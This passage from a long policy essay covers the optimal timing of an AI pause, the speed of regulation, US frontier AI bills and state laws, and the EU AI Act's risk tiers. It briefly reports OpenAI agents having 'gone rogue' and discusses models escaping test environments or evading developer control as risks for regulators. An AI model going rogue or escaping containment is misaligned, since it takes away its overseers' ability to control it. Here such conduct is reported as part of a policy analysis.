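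Hardly anyone faces that choice, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The table gives some of his answers. "10% a year" means each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Speed of safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
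| 50% a year | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The eight-month answer comes from weighing the drop in risk against the deaths that occur during the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes. A fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the extra deaths from waiting come to about 2% of people. The gain and loss are almost equal from the start, so it isn't worth waiting long. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by 5 points and the extra deaths come to little more than 1%, so it's worth waiting much longer.

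These results depend heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice would fall from 97% to 33%. In Bostrom's timing formula, the same change lengthens the eight-month wait to almost 11 years. His case for short delays therefore depends on superintelligence nearly abolishing ageing. If it only made people richer, Jones's ceiling on the value of wealth would apply.

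Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have a system ready but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system. His model assumes very fast safety progress for the first 3.6 months, fairly fast progress for another year, and slower progress after that. The best pause in the model is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years long, exactly the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. Those numbers are therefore not independent evidence that a short pause is enough, though they do support his more general advice to save the pause for the period when researchers learn fastest.

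That advice seems to conflict with Lifland's, which is to pause as soon as possible. The conflict is smaller if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, because AI that can automate AI research would then arrive in 2027 and the late stage would be close. It is also smaller if today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones that some of the burst of safety progress is already available.

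The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. People who are sick or poor also have more to gain from an early launch, and Jones finds the same for the poor, who benefit most from extra growth. The people who would lose most from a pause are therefore not mainly the owners of AI companies.

Critics object most strongly to what Bostrom leaves out. He counts only people alive now, so he treats human extinction as the loss of 8 billion lives and gives no weight to the generations that would have followed. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another pointed out that a count of healthy years misses other things people want, including for the world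 not to end. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Bostrom replied that he regards this viewpoint as only one part of ethics, worth examining separately. That is fair, and the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy. But including future people can reverse the answer in many cells of the table, because the loss from waiting hardly changes while the loss from extinction becomes vastly larger.

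### How six weeks can shrink to three days

All these models assume that society gets the delay it chooses. In practice, a company can start a training run six weeks late and reach dangerous capabilities almost on schedule. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training delays those capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

During those weeks, researchers could still run smaller experiments, improve the post-training of existing models and look for better methods. Whatever they find goes into the delayed run, so the model that arrives six weeks late is better than the one that would have arrived on time. The main loss is that researchers spend about six weeks working with the previous model instead of a better one. If that slows them by about 6%, they lose two and a half days. The 6% is illustrative and doesn't come from Lifland's model,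 but it gives a sense of how small the effect on research must be.

Waiting periods do more, because they apply to every new model and directly delay its use in research. Lifland estimates how much they would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

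| Wait before each new model helps with research | Automated AI research | Automated white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

A 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days because each late model makes the next one later too. But the delays don't add up in full, since researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days if all research stopped each time,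 more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

The two sets of estimates agree, but this is weak evidence because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. A company that could avoid the rule by calling an improvement minor would lose less time.

These estimates measure only when capabilities arrive, which is just one part of safety. If Anthropic's security and alignment work during the six weeks makes the next model noticeably safer, the delay lowers the risk even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. The delay also barely postpones the benefits of more capable AI, so *B* in the break-even rule is close to zero and even a small gain in safety would justify the delay. It may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't give governments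 or other laboratories a useful amount of extra time.

### What would a longer delay have to cover?

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not produce the extra year or two he hopes for. Even their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year. A longer delay would require slowing the research itself, including the growing share done by AI systems.

One form of delay would stop companies from using new models internally. The rule would have to cover unfinished models too, because the copies that developers regularly save during training, called checkpoints, can be useful long before the final version is ready. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The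 wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The proposal lets training continue during the wait because a rule that also blocked the next checkpoint would encourage companies to submit fewer of them for testing.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The AI helping with a company's research would then be well behind its best model, instead of barely behind as under a 14-day wait. Lifland also favours a direct limit on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei's preferred method, blocking unsafe models, wouldn't necessarily slow the research that leads to the next model.

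A delay must also cover every leading company, and a delay of several years would need to include China. The AI Futures Project's Plan A attempts this, and aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the plan would delay it by 12 years. At the invented rate of 20 million lives a year, that would postpone benefits worth up to 240 million lives, and the plan would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points to make up for that alone. Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small will take many years, could easily believe the plan would lower it that much. Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the entire risk below 3% would have to reject the plan even if it removed all of that risk.

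## Why do some want regulation to speed up instead?

A pause until guardrails exist would give the law time to catch up with AI, but lawmakers could also close the gap by moving faster. People who prefer faster regulation blame slow institutions for the gap, and think that holding back technology gives up its benefits without fixing those institutions. For example, if Congress needs five years to pass an AI law, a one-year pause would still leave the law four years late.

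Technology changes faster than law, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. A legislature has to gather evidence and find a majority, an agency then has to write detailed rules, and companies may challenge those rules in court. Amodei accepts that this slowness is often justified, because governments have grave powers. But he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. In June 2026 he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind.

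Rushing regulation has its own risk. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. Legislators who wrote an AI law in 2020 would hardly have thought of AI agents that attack other companies' computers. But if legislators wait until businesses everywhere run on AI agents, they may find that nobody is willing to switch them off.

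The pacing problem is a reason to legislate early, although the Collingridge dilemma suggests that early laws will miss their targets. In a bill analysis, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the International AI Safety Report on this tradeoff. The report warned that early measures might turn out to be useless, but that waiting for strong evidence could make a sudden jump in AI's abilities impossible to manage.

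In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic tried to escape the dilemma by asking for disclosure first. Companies would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and legislators could later aim stricter rules at the risks that had appeared. Anthropic had already had trouble with fixed rules of its own. When it gave itself a list of safety requirements, Amodei wrote, the ones that mattered very little were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Legislators find it much harder to rewrite a statute than a company does to rewrite its own list.

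### From publishing tests to blocking models

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. These testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework also included fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which would rise with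 repeated violations.

In November he set out five principles for legislation:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
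4. A company would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The June plan would have let the government stop a release. The November principles also cover training and internal use, which matters because the incidents of 2026 happened before release or during tests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combined blocking powers "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent.

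OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. In early June, Altman was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approval before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. OpenAI's plan at the time included an outside evaluator who couldn't block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that policymakers would still have to create most of what the plan relied on, including its thresholds and the assessment bodies.

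On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements. Some of its agents had already gone rogue, and it was concerned that AI could accelerate its own development (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). It wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These gates would presumably block the release of models that fail, which is close to what Altman had opposed three months earlier.

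A top OpenAI executive also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July.

### Five ways to make rules faster

Congress can set a law's aims and leave the technical details to an agency, much as the aviation agency updates its standards without a new act each time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is essential at the federal level, where updating a law can take years even when most people agree on the change. It says an agency should be able to adjust which models and developers the law covers and which incidents those developers must report. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI's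 comments on the Draft Report*, also want a capable body to keep the list of covered models up to date, and they suggest periodic reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose.

But agencies can be slow too, because they usually have to publish a draft and answer comments before the final rule takes effect. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a vaguely worded law is more likely to lead to lawsuits. Delegating to agencies also gives more power to whoever is president.

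**Capability triggers.** A law can attach duties to what a model can do, so that it automatically covers new models. For example, it might require stronger security for any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Capabilities are hard to measure, which is also a problem for a pause based on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises another problem with rules aimed at models: powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on how much computing power they use. A model that passes every test alone might cross the threshold once a customer builds it into a larger system.

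Legislators can avoid some of this by regulating the company. New York's law, for instance, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone can check a company's revenue, but the law would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

Incident reporting is probably the quickest duty to introduce, because companies can start reporting accidents before anyone has agreed on how to test a model. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours to report. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if it harms nobody. Since no networked environment is perfectly secure, companies might have to train models that don't try to escape.

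Companies could also cut the number of reports by looking less carefully. Even an honest company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August.

**Interim audits.** Outside auditors can begin work before a regulator is ready to license them. Evaluators already do similar work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. A law could make this access compulsory immediately and add professional standards later, though companies might choose lenient auditors. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

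**Emergency powers.** A government might need to act within days in an emergency, but Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California's law doesn't provide for one. A bill that Anthropic quietly gave to lawmakers shows that choosing a threshold is difficult.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft bill only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

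Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the company and its users. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the draft bill didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

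A rule like this would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, so it could work against a known, demonstrable flaw. It would do little about a model whose safety nobody can establish, which is closer to the situation METR described in its reviews. Supporters of a pause want the company to have to prove that its model is safe.

A lower threshold, however, gives officials more room to punish companies they dislike. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the Trump administration already runs a "de facto AI model licensing system" without clear limits from Congress. Lifland expects disputed judgments under any law, because the science of measuring risk is so poor. He would still let the government block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

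### State laws and the release calendar

The states have moved faster than Congress. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
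| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026 and its successor in November, so a leading company can replace its best model in under three months. Companies can easily file incident reports within that interval, but the Illinois law's audit requirement starts about 17 months after the law's signing, long enough for a company on that schedule to release around six more models. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, the first compulsory audits will come after the event that most needed examining.

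This comparison slightly understates the value of audits. A company's security and reporting habits change more slowly than its models, so an annual inspection can still find serious faults. But it can't be relied on to judge each new model before release.

California's law was able to take effect three months after signing partly because leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by researchers at the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that match industry practice became law. Legislators can move quickly when they require what companies already do, but duties that would change companies' behaviour, such as independent audits, have taken longer.

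### Who can override the states?

A federal law could extend these duties to the whole country or eliminate them. Lawyers call it preemption when Congress overrides state law. A preempting law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from setting stricter rules.

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, without offering any federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei publicly opposed this, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. President Trump later signed an executive order to curtail state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them, and the states kept legislating.

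Anthropic's position has been less consistent than Amodei's essays suggest. In June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden the frontier rules in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

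The FRONTIER Act would override the same three laws. Its supporters can fairly say that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty, and that a federal regulator could hire experts whom most states can't attract. But a federal ceiling would stop the fastest legislatures from setting stricter rules. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could revise its law fairly easily. If a federal ceiling proved too weak, only Congress could raise it, unless it had already given an agency that power. Anthropic's October draft set a ceiling but gave no agency the power to raise it. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model.

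The FRONTIER Act, like the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse in early January unless it passes first. Democrats will control the new Congress, and Parekh says Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for it. Some senators also want a special AI committee. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

Trump has said the government could add guardrails, and six companies have already accepted audits under his voluntary accord. A law on audits and incident reports is therefore probably easier to pass than one that lets officials stop a training run. In exchange, the administration will probably want the federal law to override state AI laws. Supporters of state laws would then have to decide whether a modest national standard is worth giving up the stricter ones that states may write later.

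### Rules written by the companies they bind

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve it instead of the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He added in his newsletter that Amodei's concern had not been enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

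Regulatory capture can make rules too heavy or too light. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that heavy rules favour large companies. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare start-ups from these rules, but he reports that start-ups dispute whether they do.

The October draft is better evidence of the other kind. Its evaluators could certify themselves, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. By contrast, the definitions in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) require evaluators to have a licence. Hashim thinks the Anthropic draft has better provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research, but judges it much weaker overall. He thinks Anthropic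 was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it. That would explain the court hearings, but not why the evaluators needed no licence.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had promoted since June. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company's head of federal affairs called the wording on preemption "not precise enough". Publicity evidently works against regulatory capture, although the public saw this draft only because somebody leaked it. Companies will have to help write technical rules, since they know most about the technology, but legislators can at least insist that they do it publicly.

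Haste can also produce bad rules, even when no company interferes. Frazier cites a proposal by legislators in Utah and Washington to make AI companions remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and they might lead people to ignore more important warnings. He wants laws to require data on whether they are working and to expire unless legislators renew them.

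Expiry dates suit rules of that kind because little happens if one lapses by accident. They are riskier for a power to block dangerous models, because a deadlocked Congress could let it expire just when the government needed it. Regular agency reviews of that power would be safer. Leicht adds that delay can itself lead to hasty rules, because frightened policymakers will adopt a flawed slowdown later if nobody works out how to enforce one now.

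A third complaint is that asking for regulation lets companies delay restraining themselves. A company can safely demand a strict law if it expects Congress to reject it. Four days after Amodei's September essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved had named a model that would arrive later because of it.

The complaint was fair in September, but both leading companies have since answered part of it. Altman said that month that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). At the end of November, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic also held back training that autumn. In an essay published the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on AI's capabilities. Parekh notes that they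 proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Anthropic announced its six-week delay together with its request to Congress. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Voluntary restraint by two companies doesn't bind a third, so there is a real reason to demand a law.

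### When rules and a slowdown need each other

Faster rules and a slowdown both aim to have guardrails working before dangerous models arrive, so more of one means less of the other is needed. Suppose a working audit system is 24 months away and dangerous models are 18 months away, which leaves a gap of six months. If Congress saves three months by letting auditors start under interim standards, a slowdown has to delay dangerous models by only three months.

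Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would supply about two of those months, which leaves about one still needed. But the waiting period is part of a proposed law and can't delay anything until Congress passes it. Before then, any extra time has to come from companies that slow down voluntarily or from an administration using its existing powers.

A lasting slowdown also needs rules, because a company that holds back on its own cannot be sure its rivals will do the same. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic regulation and extending it through international agreements. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

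Faster regulation and a pause conflict when people accept one in place of the other. A weak federal law that overrode the states could use up the political will for anything stronger, and companies could cite it as proof that no slowdown was necessary. A long fight over a pause could also keep Congress from passing incident-reporting or audit requirements that most members might accept.

The choice also depends on what the rules are supposed to achieve. If Westover is right that nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, quicker approvals would produce bad decisions sooner, and only a slowdown would give researchers time to learn how to judge such models. But slowing development wouldn't fix a flawed program that a bank or a court already uses, so rules would have to.

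## What makes some uses of AI higher-risk than others?

An error that is trivial in one use of AI can be ruinous in another. Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers badly wrong. If it drafts 1,000 emails, about 20 contain a blunder, which the senders can usually catch before sending. If it advises on 1,000 parole applications, about 20 people may stay in prison when they should go free, or go free and hurt someone. A serious error also does more harm when people can't see it, challenge it or avoid the system. A prisoner may never find out what the program got wrong, and can't ask for a different parole board.

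Lawmakers can regulate higher-risk uses or the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, does both, though most of it concerns uses.

### The AI Act's four levels

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

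The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added that ban, still allows companies to develop the technical ability to generate such images. It prohibits them from selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and will foreseeably be misused for it.

The next level, high-risk, is where most of the Act's duties apply. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as the safety component of a surgical robot. Others are high-risk because of the decision they help to make. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the eight areas that the Act covers:

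- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit, public benefits, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. A program that scores a person's creditworthiness does, for example, but one that assesses a company from its balance sheet does not. The Commission can add uses to the list and has to review it every year.

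The next tier down covers systems whose main danger is deception. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, warned small businesses to prepare for this duty, among others. Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Everything else, such as spam filters, is minimal-risk and carries almost no duties under the Act.

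The levels have one large omission. The Act exempts military and national security systems, so it doesn't classify weapons at all.

### Exemptions for small tasks

A program can work in a listed area without affecting anyone's life much. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems that pose no significant risk and do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives two examples, converting unstructured information into structured data and sorting documents into categories. A program that copies each applicant's qualifications into a spreadsheet might therefore be exempt.

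A program that scores job applicants would not be exempt, because the exemption never applies to profiling, which means evaluating people by automatically processing their personal data. Having a manager approve each score wouldn't change this. The European Commission says the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't also be a reason to exempt them. A company also can't gain an exemption by dividing a hiring tool into several harmless-looking parts. The Commission treats the parts as one system if their combined output influences the decision, even when they are separate AI agents.

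The weak point is that each company decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons and register the system, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. But a regulator with thousands of registrations may not check a particular one until somebody complains.

### What a provider has to do

High-risk systems are legal, but the company that sells one, called the provider, must meet many requirements. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, groups them under governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and monitoring.

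Before its first sale, a company that sells software to rank job applicants has to identify what could go wrong, check its training data for bias, and test the software's accuracy and security. It must also keep technical records, explain the software's limits to employers, and design it so that a person can understand and override a ranking. The company then has to confirm that it has met these requirements, which it can do itself for most uses on the list. An outside body is needed mainly for biometrics. After the sale, the company has to keep monitoring the software and report serious incidents.

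The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, has fewer duties. It must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and tell applicants that the system is being used.

### Sixteen more months

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start.

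| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Chatbot disclosure and other transparency duties |
| December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output by systems already on sale |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
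| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The official reason for the delay was that the tools for complying didn't exist. The Act sets broad requirements and relies on European standards bodies to supply the technical details. If a company follows an official standard, the law presumes that it complies. Without one, every company has to guess how much accuracy or oversight is enough. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Several countries had also been slow to set up their regulators. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on what counts as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on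 19 May.

Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo supports lighter rules but thinks the Omnibus was a missed opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will face much the same burden in December 2027, and some will ask for another delay.

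People who are subject to these systems have the opposite complaint. They must wait 16 more months for protections that the EU adopted in 2024, and much longer for some systems. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that design without complying until it makes significant changes. A company with a mediocre hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then avoid improving it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, attributes the changes to a growing political debate over balancing innovation and competitiveness against public protection.

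When the guardrails for high-risk uses weren't ready, European lawmakers postponed them and let the uses continue, which is almost the reverse of a pause until guardrails exist. They could instead have barred new high-risk systems until the standards were published. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply in the meantime, but they usually help people only after something has gone wrong.

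### Drawing the line around the model

A law that regulates AI by its use works best for software with one job. A general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, and its maker may not know how customers plan to use it. The AI Act judges a system by its "intended purpose", meaning what the provider says the system is for in its instructions, advertising and contracts.

Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently rule out the high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show managers using the system to choose between candidates. A strict reading could make almost any popular chatbot high-risk. If regulators read the guidelines loosely, a company could exclude hiring in all its documents while employers kept using its chatbot to hire.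 The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the Sanders–Casar pause. Engineers can estimate the number before training starts:

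operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, that it reads. Two are used to make a prediction and four to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 16 trillion tokens uses 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would use 1.02 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

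Computation is a convenient measure because companies know it in advance and can't easily dispute it, but it misses much of what later training adds. A revenue threshold, like the one in New York's law, exempts companies that couldn't afford to comply, but it doesn't measure anything about the model.

Testing a model's abilities is the most direct way to measure its danger. Anthropic already tests for biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety results on these and other subjects. Since a model has to exist before anyone can test it, a sensible law would probably use computation to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens to them. The AI Act partly does this, since the Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk.

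A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An official code of practice gives the details. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, under which companies must name the people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking these risks, and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties apply even if every customer uses the model harmlessly.

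### One model, four jobs

Suppose a single frontier model drafts an email, ranks job applicants, advises on parole and helps with biology research. The table shows how European law treats each task and how the two kinds of halt would affect it.

| Job | Rule on the use | A halt on the use | A halt on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Minimal risk, though the provider may have to mark the text | Would stop everyday work for little gain in safety | Today's drafting continues |
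| Ranking job applicants | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Would stop rankings by any model, old or new | Today's rankings continue |
| Advising on parole | High-risk, or banned if it relies only on profiling | Would stop the advice, even from a simple scoring program | Today's advice continues |
| Assisting biology research | None specific to research | Would stop helpful research along with dangerous research | Delays a more capable assistant but leaves today's in use |

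A customer can turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. Suppose a small firm pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot to help it hire, though the chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out that use. The AI Act can then treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, the firm could have to do the testing and record-keeping that a software company would normally do. Few small firms could manage that, and many won't know the rule exists.

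How the EU AI Act treats a model used in parole decisions depends on how the model reaches its conclusion. The European Commission classifies predictions about whether a specific person will commit a crime as high-risk, under law enforcement. Where a judge decides on parole, the rules for AI that assists courts may also apply. The Act bans predictions based only on profiling or personality traits, such as a score derived from age, address and temperament, but it allows advice that draws on a prisoner's actual conduct.

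None of the Act's eight areas covers scientific research, including biology, even though helping someone create a dangerous virus could kill far more people than a bad hiring tool could harm. A list of uses can't easily address this risk, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask for the same information. The law has to rely on the rules for the model and, in practice, on how companies control access to it.

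### The same model with two levels of access

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

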